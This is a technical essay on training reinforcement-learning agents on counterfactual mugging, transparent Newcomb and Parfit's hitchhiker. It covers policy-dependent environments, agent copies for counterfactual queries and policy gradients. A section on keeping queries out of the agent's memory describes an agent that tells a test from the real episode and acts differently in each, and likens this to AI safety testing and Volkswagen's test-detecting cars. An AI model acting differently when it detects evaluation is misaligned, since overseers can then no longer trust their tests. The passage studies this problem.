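# Rewarding an agent for what it would do on observations it never receives

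## Three problems in which an unseen observation decides the payoff

In most textbook problems in decision theory, the payoff depends on what the agent does and on facts about the world that are unaffected by how the agent decides. In a smaller family of problems, someone predicts how the agent would respond to a particular observation and uses that prediction to decide whether to reward it, even if the agent never makes the observation. Philosophers have mostly asked what a rational person would do in such cases. Training an artificial agent on these problems raises a further difficulty, because the reward has to depend on behaviour that the agent may never display.

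The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) describes the usual setup. At each step, an agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a function from histories to actions (or to probabilities over actions), so it specifies what the agent would do after every possible history, including those that never occur. Two agents with different policies can therefore behave identically throughout an episode, which is one run of the problem from start to finish.

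In the three problems below, episodes are very short, and a policy amounts to a small lookup table from observations to actions. Dollars stand for whatever the agent values.

### Counterfactual mugging

Nesov (2009) posed this problem in *Counterfactual Mugging*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A predictor named Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. On tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 on heads. (Nesov's version swaps heads and tails.) Omega is honest, predicts correctly, and plays only once. The agent learns of the game only after the coin has landed, so it cannot commit to paying beforehand.

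Before the toss, a policy of paying on heads has an expected value of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(-100) + \tfrac{1}{2}(10{,}000) = 4{,}950$$

dollars, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of zero. After heads, the comparison is between losing $100 and losing nothing, and refusing looks better. The $10,000 belonged to a toss that went the other way. Both calculations are correct. They differ in whether they average over the two sides of the coin or look only at the side that came up.

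In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) wrote the problem as a program in which the agent is a function. If the coin lands heads, the program runs the function on the input "heads" and deducts $100 if the output is to pay. If the coin lands tails, the program gives the agent no input. Instead, it runs a predictor on the agent's function with the input "heads" and adds $10,000 if the predicted output is to pay. The payoff in a tails episode therefore depends entirely on how the agent would respond to heads, which it does not see in that episode.

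The problem doesn't require a predictor with Omega's powers. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give a card game that they regard as equivalent. Alice draws a card that is High or Low with equal chance, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability *p* that the card is High, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. (Bob minimizes his own losses by being honest.) Suppose Alice draws Low. If she shows it, Bob says zero and she loses nothing, her best possible result. But if she is someone who shows Low cards, Bob will be certain that a hidden card is High, and she loses a dollar whenever she draws High. That policy costs her 50 cents on average. Never showing the card leaves Bob at one half and costs her 25 cents every time. Bob has to be good at working out what Alice would have done with the other card, but he needs no special access to her mind.

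### Transparent Newcomb

The transparent Newcomb problem is a variant of Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the original, an agent may take one or both of two boxes. Box A visibly holds $1,000. Box B is opaque, and holds $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take box B alone, and nothing otherwise. In the transparent version, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), the agent can see into both boxes before choosing. The predictor has put the $1,000,000 in box B only if she predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full.

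An agent looking at two full boxes can have $1,001,000 by taking both or $1,000,000 by taking one. Taking both is plainly better by then. Now suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, and compare policies. An agent that takes one box when both are full, and takes the $1,000 when box B is empty, can expect

$$0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 0.01 \times 1{,}000 = 990{,}010$$

dollars. An agent that always takes both can expect

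$$0.99 \times 1{,}000 + 0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 = 11{,}000.$$

If the predictor is perfect, the second agent never sees a full box. It sees an empty one because of what it would have done if it had seen a full one.

Suppose the predictor filled the box whenever she expected the agent to take one box, with no mention of what the agent sees. An agent could then adopt the policy of taking one box exactly when the million is missing. If she fills the box, it takes both, and if she leaves it empty, it takes one, so she is always wrong and cannot be a reliable predictor. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) avoids this by letting the prediction depend on the agent's policy instead of its eventual action. The policy fixes how the agent would respond to a full box, so a predictor can get that response right whatever the policy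 is.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

The hitchhiker problem comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), with Parfit himself as the traveller. His car breaks down in a desert at midnight, and he offers the only other driver a reward for taking him home, where the money is. He never does anything he believes will be worse for him, and paying the reward once he is home would be worse for him. Because he cannot lie convincingly, the driver can tell that he would not pay, and leaves him there for the night. Parfit says he cannot simply decide to keep the promise, because he cannot decide to do what he knows he will not do.

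In later versions, a traveller who is left behind dies instead of spending an uncomfortable night. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the driver's price is $1,000, to be withdrawn from a cash machine in town, and being left behind is equivalent to losing $1,000,000. The driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once in town, the traveller saves $1,000 by refusing to pay, but a policy of refusing is much worse than a policy of paying. If the driver is also 99% accurate at predicting payment, a traveller who would refuse can expect to lose $990,000, and one who would pay can expect to lose $10,990.

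Yudkowsky and Soares hold that this is the same problem as the full-box version of transparent Newcomb. Arriving in town corresponds to seeing box B full, and paying the driver corresponds to leaving the $1,000 in box A. With their numbers the match is exact:

| What happens | Hitchhiker | Transparent Newcomb |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor helps, and the agent gives up $1,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 |
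| The predictor helps, and the agent keeps $1,000 | $0 | $1,001,000 |
| The predictor does not help | −$1,000,000 | $1,000 |

Each Newcomb payoff is the hitchhiker payoff plus $1,001,000, and adding a constant to every outcome cannot change which choice is better. The one remaining difference is that an agent facing an empty box B could still leave the $1,000, while a traveller abandoned in the desert has no decision left to make. The table assumes that the agent takes the $1,000.

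Many people nevertheless want to pay the driver but take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect this is due to framing, because dying of thirst is vivid and cheating a rescuer feels immoral in a way that cheating a predictor does not. That seems right, and it is a reason to distrust the hitchhiker story as evidence about rational choice, since people may want to pay partly out of gratitude.

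### Why the standard theories refuse and an updateless agent pays

Two theories dominate the academic literature. Both evaluate an action *a* after an observation *o* by its expected utility *U*, and they differ in how they suppose that the agent takes the action:

$$\text{CDT: } \mathbb{E}[U \mid do(A=a),\, O=o] \qquad\qquad \text{EDT: } \mathbb{E}[U \mid A=a,\, O=o]$$

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an agent should choose the action with the best causal consequences, given what it has observed. The *do* in the formula means setting the action from outside, without changing anything the action does not cause. A CDT agent that has seen heads knows that handing over $100 will not change how the coin landed and will only leave it $100 poorer. Likewise, the full box stays full whichever boxes the agent takes, and the traveller stays safe in town whether or not they pay. Even if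 the agent knows that agents who pay do better on average, it refuses, because the prediction has already been made.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) says to choose the action that would be the best news, given what one has observed. In the original Newcomb problem, taking one box is excellent news about the contents of the opaque box, so an EDT agent takes one box, while a CDT agent takes two. If the box is transparent, the agent already knows that the million is there and can learn nothing more about that from its choice. Similarly, an EDT agent that has seen heads would learn from paying only that it had lost $100. (For both theories, this assumes that the agent is sure it is the real one and not a simulated copy that the predictor is running.) Yudkowsky and Soares point out the odd consequence that an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold before meeting the transparent boxes, since without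 seeing the million it would take one box and probably get rich.

An updateless agent pays because it asks which policy was best before the observation came in. The ex ante optimal policy is the one with the highest expected payoff as judged before any observation arrives, and to be updateless is to choose by that policy even after an observation that makes its prescribed action costly. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, describes the procedure in two stages. The agent first computes the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs, without looking at its actual input, and keeps the best mapping. It then looks at the input and returns whatever the mapping assigns to it:

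$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi], \qquad a = \pi^{*}(o)$$

In counterfactual mugging, the best mapping from observations to actions assigns "pay" to "heads", so the agent pays when it sees heads. It uses the observation to look up its action, but still includes the tails branch when calculating the expected payoff.

Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares defend, is updateless, and its followers also imagine changing the output of their decision procedure everywhere it runs, including inside a predictor. MacDermott and colleagues separate these two features and find that updatelessness alone accounts for taking one box in transparent Newcomb, since updateless versions of both CDT and EDT do so. They also show that choosing a policy instead of an action is not enough, because an agent that first conditions on seeing a full box will still choose a policy that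 takes both boxes.

### The dispute over whether paying is rational

Everyone in this debate accepts the expected values, but they disagree about what an agent should make of them once it has seen heads and gains nothing by paying. Schwarz (2018), a philosopher who had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, raises the same issue with a blackmail case in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Someone can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. A functional decision theorist refuses, because people who would refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz replies that this person is already being blackmailed, so avoiding blackmail is no longer an option.

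Schwarz also doubts that results can settle the question, because which agents do better depends on which ones are compared. Among agents who see a full box, those who take both boxes leave with $1,000 more than those who take one, and the same is true among agents who see an empty box. One-boxers do better only if the comparison includes how often each kind of agent sees a full box. Schwarz accepts that this can be worth counting, and says it is the relevant question for an engineer who wants to build an agent that does well over its lifetime. But he denies that the engineer's answer determines what the agent should choose once it is in the situation. He also concedes that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

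The usual reply appeals to prior commitment. Given advance notice, CDT and EDT agents would both bind themselves to pay. Nesov's example is a contract with a third party that costs the agent $1,000 if it refuses to pay Omega. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* treats it as a defect that these agents approve of an agreement beforehand and reject it when the time comes. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an action, it is rational to act as if one had. An agent that reliably does so collects the same money without needing a contract or advance notice.

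The weak point is the inference that an act is rational because it was rational to bind oneself to it. One commenter on Nesov's post objected that precommitting is possible only before the toss, and that Omega is asking for something else. Parfit had already attacked a general principle of the same kind, using the case of a robber who threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane, so the threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug was rational, but what he does under its influence, such as inviting the robber to go ahead, is still irrational. Parfit calls this rational irrationality. A CDT defender can say the same of the hitchhiker, who has every reason to want to be someone who pays but makes a mistake when he does. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a theory is a poor standard of rationality if its followers would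 replace it at the first opportunity. The dispute is by then largely about whether "rational" applies to single acts or to the policies behind them.

In a variant that another commenter on Nesov's post describes, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would have paid on the other side. An agent that pays on both sides gains $9,900 either way, and one that refuses on both gets nothing. Paying is therefore better however the coin lands, so the argument for it doesn't require averaging over the two outcomes. A CDT agent still refuses, because its answer on heads affects only whether it loses the $100.

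Another objection is that for every predictor who rewards paying, one can invent another who punishes it. Commenters on Nesov's post imagined "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to agents that would have refused Omega. If an agent meets No-mega with probability *p* and Omega otherwise, paying is worth 4,950(1 − *p*) dollars and refusing is worth 10,000*p*, so paying wins only while *p* is below about 0.33. This doesn't refute updatelessness, but it shows that a policy is "ex ante optimal" only relative to specified probabilities for the situations the agent might face. Demski and Garrabrant see a deeper limit, which is that doing what one's earlier self would have chosen makes sense only if that earlier self could foresee all the possibilities.

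In Schwarz's own version of the complaint, someone punishes agents for using functional decision theory, regardless of what they do. That case is easier to set aside, because the predictors in the three problems respond only to what the agent would do, not to how it decides. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) makes this an explicit assumption. Its optimality result requires that the agent's models be correct and that a decision theory affect utility only through the act it implies.

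### What an ordinary training environment leaves out

For a developer the engineer's question is the natural one, since training scores an agent over many episodes. It might seem enough to code up the coin toss and let the agent learn. An ordinary environment cannot pose the problem, however. Ryabko and Hutter, in *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence*, write the standard assumption as a probability

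$$\mu(x_k \mid z_{<k}\, y_k),$$

where *x* is the next observation and reward, *z* is the history before step *k*, and *y* is the action the agent has just taken. The policy does not appear. An agent influences what it receives only through what it does.

In counterfactual mugging, that assumption makes it impossible to reward an agent for being willing to pay. An agent that would have paid on heads and one that would have refused act identically on tails, so the environment must give both the same tails reward, *r*. The payer's expected reward is then *r*/2 − 50 and the refuser's is *r*/2. Refusing is better by $50 whatever the value of *r*, so an agent that learns to refuse has correctly solved a problem other than counterfactual mugging.

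The obvious fixes also change the problem. The environment could determine the rescue after the traveller pays or refuses, but then the traveller is just buying a ride. It could instead base the rescue on the agent's actions in earlier episodes, but then paying in one episode earns a rescue in a later one, and a CDT agent that cares about later episodes will pay too. Nesov made his game a single encounter to rule out that motive.

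The three problems need a policy-dependent environment, which *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) contrasts with the standard kind. In a policy-dependent environment, rewards or the situations that follow may depend directly on the policy. To build one, a developer has to give the environment a way to determine what the agent would do on an observation it has not received, for instance by running a copy of the agent, and then let the result change the reward.

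## How an environment finds out what the agent would do

Some problems with a predictor can do without a counterfactual query, the step in which the environment finds out what the agent would do on an observation it hasn't received. In the original Newcomb problem, the agent sees the same closed box whatever is inside. A programmer can let the agent choose first and then fill the box to match, and the rewards come out as if someone had predicted the choice in advance. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, note that an ordinary Markov decision process can represent this version, as long as the agent cannot randomize in a way the predictor fails to foresee. (A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard model in reinforcement learning. The current state and the action fix the probabilities of the next state and the reward.)

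The environment can't use that shortcut in counterfactual mugging, transparent Newcomb and the hitchhiker problem, where it has to respond to a choice the agent has not made yet and may never make.

### Three formal types

Bell and colleagues make a small change to the MDP. Their Newcomblike decision process (NDP) has a transition function *T* and a reward function *R*, as an MDP does, but both take the policy π as an extra argument:

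$$s' \sim T(s, a, \pi), \qquad r \sim R(s, a, s', \pi).$$

Here *s* is the current state, *a* the action and *s′* the next state. Because π gives the probability of each action in every state, the reward in one state can depend on what the agent would do in another. In counterfactual mugging, the expected reward after tails is 10,000 × π(pay | heads) dollars.

*T* and *R* also have values for actions that the policy never takes, so an NDP can describe what happens when an agent with a one-boxing policy takes both boxes just once. In Bell and colleagues' version of the original Newcomb problem, taking one box yields 10 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, where *p* is the policy's own probability of taking one box. Taking both boxes always adds 5. The expected reward of the policy is therefore

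$$p \cdot 10p + (1-p)(5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p.$$

Under any fixed policy, two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing. But always one-boxing earns 10, while always two-boxing earns 5.

Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, give the environment more. Their extended environment receives the agent as an input and can simulate it on any history. If *x* is a percept (a reward together with an observation) and *y* an action, the environment computes each new percept from π as well as the history:

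$$x_{n+1} = \mu(\pi,\, x_1y_1 \dots x_ny_n).$$

The agent π is a function of the whole history, including past rewards, so it includes whatever learning the agent does along the way. The example environment Ignore Rewards uses this. After each action, it computes what the agent would have done with the same history except that every reward so far had been zero. It gives a reward of 1 if the two actions match and −1 if they don't. *Pseudo-visibility* (Alexander and Pedersen, 2021) describes the difference between NDPs and extended environments in terms of training. An NDP queries the policy as it stands at that step, while an extended environment can query how the agent would act after training it never had.

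Another of Alexander and colleagues' examples, Tempting Button, closely resembles counterfactual mugging. The agent passes through a series of rooms, a quarter of which contain a button. In a room with a button, the agent gets a reward of 1 for pushing it and −1 for leaving it alone. In a room without one, the agent's action makes no difference. The environment checks whether the agent would have pushed a button in that room, and gives a reward of −1 if so and 1 if not. Always pushing averages −0.5 per room and never pushing averages 0.5, so the best policy is never to push, even in rooms where pushing would earn 1. This environment changes only the latest observation, which Alexander and colleagues give as the limit of what an NDP can query. The three problems about Omega, the boxes and the driver also stay within that limit.

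A third type, the Newcombian problem, comes from infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to learn and decide when none of one's hypotheses fully describes the world. It is a map from a policy and the past observations to a distribution over the next observation:

$$\nu : \Pi_H \times O^{<H} \to \Delta O.$$

*H* is the number of steps in an episode, Π with subscript *H* is the set of deterministic policies for such episodes, the middle term is the set of observation sequences shorter than *H*, and Δ*O* is the set of probability distributions over observations. A separate loss function scores the finished episode between 0 and 1. Counterfactual mugging takes three lines, with payoffs treated as final observations:

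- Before any observation, ν gives heads and tails probability one half each.
- After heads, ν gives "−$100" if π(heads) = pay, and "$0" otherwise.
- After tails, ν gives "+$10,000" if π(heads) = pay, and "$0" otherwise.

If winning $10,000 counts as a loss of 0 and paying $100 as a loss of 1, the paying policy has an expected loss of 0.5 and the refusing policy about 0.99. Paying is still the better policy, as it was in dollars.

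The function ν does not take the agent's action as an argument, since a deterministic policy and the past observations already determine it. As a result, ν specifies no outcome for an agent that departs from its own policy, whereas an NDP does. These policies respond only to observations, so a Newcombian problem cannot query what the agent would do after an action it never takes. An extended environment can, so it can reward differences that no ordinary environment could detect.

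### Agents that no ordinary environment can tell apart

Alexander and colleagues call a history *possible* for an agent if each action in it is the one the agent would have taken at that point. Two agents are *traditionally equivalent* if they act alike on every history possible for them. Two such agents in the same ordinary environment will produce the same sequence of actions, observations and rewards forever, because neither ever reaches a point where they would differ.

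An extended environment can still pay them differently, and Alexander and colleagues prove it (their Proposition 6) by constructing one. Fix an observation *o* and two actions, *a* and *b*. Before the first step, the environment runs the agent on the history

$$\langle (0,o),\; b,\; (0,o) \rangle,$$

in which the agent has received a reward of 0 with observation *o*, taken action *b*, and received the same percept again. If the agent would now take *a*, its first real reward is 1. Otherwise it is 0. Every later reward is 0 whatever happens.

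Suppose one agent always chooses *a*, and a second agent chooses *b* on this history and *a* on every other. Neither agent opens with *b*, so the history is impossible for both, and they are traditionally equivalent. But the first agent earns a total of 1 and the second earns 0.

The environment is contrived, but it is enough to prove that watching an agent in ordinary environments, for however long, cannot always reveal what reward an extended environment will give it. This case is more extreme than counterfactual mugging, where "heads" is the agent's first observation and no earlier action contradicts it, so the history is possible for every agent. An ordinary environment that shows heads will immediately distinguish an agent that pays from one that refuses, so the two are not traditionally equivalent. The same holds for seeing a full box or arriving in town, if the agent has taken no earlier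 action. Unlike a query about heads, a query about an impossible history also gives the agent a clue, because the agent appears to have done something it never does. Alexander and colleagues' "Reality Check" modification has agents respond to that clue by repeating one fixed action.

### The three problems in code

In the pseudocode below, `clone(agent)` creates the query copy, the instance of the agent that the environment runs to answer the query. The method `act` takes an observation and returns an action. Each function plays one episode and returns the reward in dollars.

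```
def counterfactual_mugging(agent):
    coin = fair_coin()
    if coin == "heads":
        action = agent.act("heads")
        return -100 if action == "pay" else 0
    answer = clone(agent).act("heads")         # <-- QUERY
    agent.act("tails")                         # has no effect
    return 10_000 if answer == "pay" else 0
```

```
def transparent_newcomb(agent):
    answer = clone(agent).act("B is full")     # <-- QUERY
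    if answer == "one box":
        action = agent.act("B is full")
        return 1_000_000 if action == "one box" else 1_001_000
    action = agent.act("B is empty")
    return 0 if action == "one box" else 1_000
```

```
def hitchhiker(agent):
    answer = clone(agent).act("in town")       # <-- QUERY
    if answer != "pay":
        return -1_000_000                      # left in the desert
    action = agent.act("in town")
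    return -1_000 if action == "pay" else 0
```

These predictors are as accurate as the copy. To simulate a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the environment can flip the copy's answer in one episode out of a hundred.

In the first function, Omega needs the query only on tails and the real agent faces the request only on heads, so no episode contains both the query and the request. In the other two, the query comes first, and its result determines whether the real agent will receive the same observation.

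### What it takes to make the copy

Almost all the difficulty is in implementing `clone`. The formal definition lets an extended environment call the agent on any history, but a learning agent's response to a long history depends on everything it learned during that history. Computing that response from scratch requires training a new agent on the whole history at every step.

Alexander and colleagues avoid this by giving the environment the agent's *class*, a template from which a program can create any number of untrained agents. Each agent has an `act` method and a `train` method, which updates the agent using the previous observation, the action, the reward and the next observation. Standard software such as OpenAI Gym, a widely used collection of training environments, also uses classes, but it never passes the agent's class to the environment. Alexander and colleagues have released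 an open-source library of extended environments that take an agent class as input.

In Ignore Rewards, for example, the environment creates one agent from the class at the start and keeps it. Whenever the real agent acts, the environment calls `act` on this stored copy and compares the two actions to set the reward. It then trains the copy on the step that just happened, using the real agent's action but a reward of zero, while the main program trains the real agent with the true reward. The copy therefore needs only one training update per step to stay up to date, however long the run lasts.

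For the three problems here, the copy needs to match the actual agent, so the environment would train it with the true rewards. This doubles the amount of training. A developer who controls the training program can instead save a checkpoint (a file with the agent's complete current state), load it as a second agent, give it the query and then delete it. This needs no extra training, but it shows only what the current agent would do. It would not help with Ignore Rewards, which depends on an agent with a different past.

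The method that takes the least compute is to read the action probabilities directly from the agent's network. Many agents use a neural network that takes an observation and outputs a probability for each action, so the environment can feed in "heads" and read the probability of paying without running an episode. For agents that learn a value for each action, the environment also has to account for exploration, because the rule for trying other actions is part of the policy. If such an agent prefers to pay but explores 10% of the time by choosing the other action, its probability of paying is 0.9, and an environment that checks only the preferred action will reward it as if it always paid.

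*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* has a working example. The agent passes the environment both its policy and the action it has drawn from that policy. A predictor of accuracy α reads the probability *p* of one-boxing and predicts one-boxing with probability

$$(2\alpha - 1)\,p + (1 - \alpha).$$

When the predictor's accuracy α is 1, it expects one-boxing with probability *p*, the agent's own probability of one-boxing. When α is 0.5, it expects one-boxing half the time, whatever the agent's policy. The closed box holds $10 if the predictor expects one-boxing, and the other box always holds $1. Raising *p* from 0 to 1 therefore adds 10(2α − 1) dollars to the expected contents of the closed box and gives up the $1 in the other, so one-boxing is best only when α exceeds 0.55. The agent knows all of this in advance, so its success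 confirms that the interface and the planning work, but doesn't show whether an agent could learn from its rewards that the predictions depend on its policy.

Bell and colleagues point out that even an environment with the agent's source code may be unable to extract exact probabilities from it, but can always estimate them by sampling actions. How the environment uses the probability also matters more than one might expect. Suppose the predictor in transparent Newcomb fills box B whenever the probability of one-boxing on a full box is above one half. An agent just over the line always gets a full box, and its expected payoff is 1,001,000 − 1,000*p* dollars. It does better the closer *p* comes to one half, but at exactly one half the box is empty. There is no best policy, only better and better ones. If the predictor instead draws a single action from the policy and fills the box when that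 action is one-boxing, the expected payoff becomes

$$p\,(1{,}001{,}000 - 1{,}000p) + (1-p)\,1{,}000 = 1{,}000 + 1{,}000{,}000p - 1{,}000p^2,$$

which is highest at *p* = 1. Sampling makes the reward vary smoothly with the policy, and Bell and colleagues show that an optimal policy always exists in that case.

For some queries, none of these methods works. In Alexander and colleagues' Reverse History environment, the agent earns 1 if it acts as it would have acted had its entire history run backwards, and −1 otherwise. At each step, the newest percept goes to the front of the reversed history. The environment can't reuse a copy trained on the previous reversed history, because the new experience would have to come before everything the copy has learned, and most agents end up different when their experience comes in a different order. So every step needs a new copy, trained from the beginning.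 Over 100,000 steps, the copies need about five billion training updates, compared with 100,000 for Ignore Rewards.

### Keeping the query out of the agent's memory

Alexander and colleagues explain that rewinding the environment, instead of using a copy of the agent, changes the problem. Suppose the environment shows the agent heads, records its answer, then resets the coin to tails and carries on. Only the environment has returned to its earlier state. The agent remembers the first pass and may act differently on the second because of it.

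Suppose that in transparent Newcomb the environment shows the agent a full box, records whether it leaves the $1,000, rewinds, and then runs the real episode. An agent that remembers the first pass can leave the $1,000 the first time and take it the second, collecting $1,001,000. Because this agent can distinguish the test from the real episode, its choice in the test doesn't show what it would do in the real one.

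Safety testing has the same weakness. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* that testing an AI system in simulation is informative only if the system cannot tell the simulation from the real world, and that the system must therefore also forget whether it has been in a simulation before. They compare a system that can tell the difference to the cars in Volkswagen's 2015 emissions scandal, whose software detected when they were being tested. In game theory, decision points that a player cannot tell apart form an *information set*, and a player who can pass through the same one twice without knowing it is *absentminded*. A well-built transparent Newcomb environment puts the query copy and the real agent in one information set. Tewolde and colleagues note that absentmindedness makes the expected payoff depend on higher powers of the action probabilities.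 The squared term in the formula above is an example, and it arises because the environment draws from the same policy once for the prediction and once for the real choice.

What the environment has to copy depends on where the agent keeps its memory. A recurrent network carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from one step to the next, so the environment has to copy the hidden state along with the weights. Every call to the network changes the hidden state, so the environment has to run the query on the copy and leave the original alone. It also has to make the copy before the agent sees the result of the coin flip. If the real agent has already seen tails, its hidden state contains that fact, and a copy made then and shown heads will have seen both results.

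A language model's memory is mostly its context, the text it has received and written so far. The environment copies this text up to the point where the two branches split, adds the message announcing heads, lets the model respond and deletes the result. If the query or its answer stays in the context, the real agent can read it. If the agent keeps notes in a file or a database, the environment needs to make separate copies of those too, since the query copy may write to them.

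When a language model reasons in text before answering, the environment cannot read the probability *p* that it will pay from a single pass through the network, because *p* depends on all the lines of reasoning the model might write first. The environment has to generate a complete response instead. In counterfactual mugging, one response is enough to get the average right, because giving the agent $10,000 whenever the sampled response is to pay yields an expected reward of $10,000*p*. Averaging over more samples only reduces the noise. For a model that pays half the time, the standard deviation of the reward is $5,000 with one sample and $1,000 with 25.

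### Pseudo-visibility

Alexander and Pedersen propose using counterfactual queries in video games. A player might drink a potion and become *pseudo-visible*, meaning that the game's other characters can still see the player but have learned to act as though they couldn't. The characters learn this before the game goes on sale, in a training environment with a stand-in for the player.

The environment draws each scene in two stages, first everything except the player and then the player on top, so it always has a picture of what the character would have seen if the player were invisible. Whenever the player is pseudo-visible, the environment queries the character's policy on that picture. If the policy's action differs from the one the character took, the environment subtracts a penalty *q* from the reward.

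The character can still choose to accept the penalty. A guard may ignore a pseudo-visible player who wanders about the room but react when the player gets close to the treasure, because losing the treasure is worse than a penalty of *q*. Raising *q* makes pseudo-visibility more like real invisibility. Alexander and Pedersen also foresee a loophole in which one soldier might take the penalty and point at the player. The others could then fire without penalty, since they would have fired at whatever their comrade was pointing at even if the player had been invisible.

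Alexander and Pedersen doubt that existing learning algorithms would cope well with such an environment, because nothing the character observes shows what it would have done otherwise. They propose running the query before the character acts and attaching the answer to the observation. The character then sees the scene together with the action it would take if the player were invisible, and only has to learn that departing from that action is penalized. They argue informally that this should help, but report no experiment.

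### Matching the agent's randomness

Pseudo-visibility also exposes a bug that is easy to miss. Programs make random choices with a pseudo-random generator, which moves along a fixed sequence of numbers with each call. If a character uses the generator to choose its real action, the generator has moved on by the time of the query. The answer may then differ from the real action even if the player had no effect on either. A character that ignores the player and turns left or right with equal probability would incur the penalty half the time.

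Alexander and Pedersen suggest giving each policy its own generator and advancing that generator only when the policy trains. They also prove that if calling the policy changes nothing, training with a penalty of *q* = 0 must produce exactly the same characters as training without any queries. A developer can test for this, and any difference means that the queries are affecting the agent.

When the environment builds agents from a class, Alexander and colleagues require the class to be *semi-deterministic*, meaning that any two of its agents with identical training within one run of the program also act identically within that run. Their behavior may differ between runs. One way to achieve this is to generate a pool of random numbers at the start and let every agent read from it without changing it. Agents that share a file and write to it would fail the condition, because running the copy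 could alter the real agent. Two neural networks with different random starting weights would also fail, even if they then trained on the same data. Alexander and colleagues had to modify standard implementations of two common learning algorithms, DQN and PPO, before using them.

Semi-determinism gives the predictor the agent's random draws as well as its probabilities, which is more than some versions of these problems require. In transparent Newcomb with matching draws, the box is full only when the agent is about to take one box, and a policy that one-boxes half the time earns $500,500 on average. If the predictor's copy of the agent makes its own draws, the agent sometimes finds a full box and takes both, which raises the average to $500,750. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that pays with probability *p* expects 4,950*p* dollars in both versions, because the query and the real request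 never occur in the same episode.

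## Which of the agent's actions the reward reinforces

Running the query makes the reward depend on what the agent would do on the observation it never receives, but what the agent learns also depends on which decisions are in its training record. The learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour on those decisions, and the query copy's answer may not be among them. Two developers can therefore use the same environment code, give the same rewards, and end up with agents that do opposite things.

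### Policy gradients from scratch

A policy-gradient method needs a policy that varies smoothly with a list of adjustable numbers θ, such as the weights of a neural network. Take a problem with a single decision. If the agent chooses action *a* with probability $\pi_\theta(a)$ and receives reward *r*(*a*), its expected reward is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\, r(a).$$

The gradient ∇*J* is the list of slopes of *J*, one for each number in θ. The method repeatedly moves θ a small step in the direction of ∇*J* to increase expected reward.

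The agent can't compute this sum, because it finds out *r*(*a*) only for the action it takes. A small rearrangement gets around the problem. The derivative of a logarithm gives $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a) = \nabla \pi_\theta(a) / \pi_\theta(a)$, so

$$\nabla J = \sum_a r(a)\,\nabla \pi_\theta(a) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\, r(a)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(a)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a)\big].$$

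The last expression is an average over actions the agent samples, so a single sampled action gives an estimate of ∇*J* that is noisy but correct on average. The training program finds the change in θ that would make the sampled action more likely and scales that change by the reward. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015) call this the score-function estimator in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, and in reinforcement learning it is usually called REINFORCE. The estimator doesn't use a derivative of *r*, so the reward can be discontinuous or come from an unknown process.

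The average of $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$ over the agent's own actions is zero, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and the slope of a constant is zero. Multiplying it by anything that doesn't depend on the action still gives zero on average. Programmers therefore subtract a *baseline*, such as the average reward, from the reward, which usually removes a lot of noise without changing the expected gradient. OpenAI's *Extra Material*, part of a tutorial on reinforcement learning, proves in a similar way that an action needs no credit for rewards that arrived before it. In an episode with several actions, the program adds up one term per action, each scaled by the rewards that came after that action.

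### The second term

Now let the environment depend on the policy. Write τ for the full record of an episode and *R*(τ) for its total reward. At step *t* the agent has history $h_t$ and takes action $a_t$, and the environment returns the percept $x_{t+1}$. The probability of the whole record is

$$P_\theta(\tau) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\; \mu_\theta(x_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t),$$

where the subscript on μ marks the unusual part, that the environment's behaviour also changes with θ. The same rearrangement works for whole episodes, so $\nabla J = \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)\,\nabla \log P_\theta(\tau)]$. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the gradient splits in two:

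$$\nabla J = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[R \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\Big]}_{\text{real actions}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[R \sum_t \nabla \log \mu_\theta(x_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)\Big]}_{\text{the environment's response}}.$$

In an ordinary environment, μ doesn't vary with θ, so the second term is zero. That is why an agent can learn by policy gradient without knowing how its environment works. A standard implementation computes only the first term, even when the environment responds to the policy, so it follows a gradient that treats the response as fixed.

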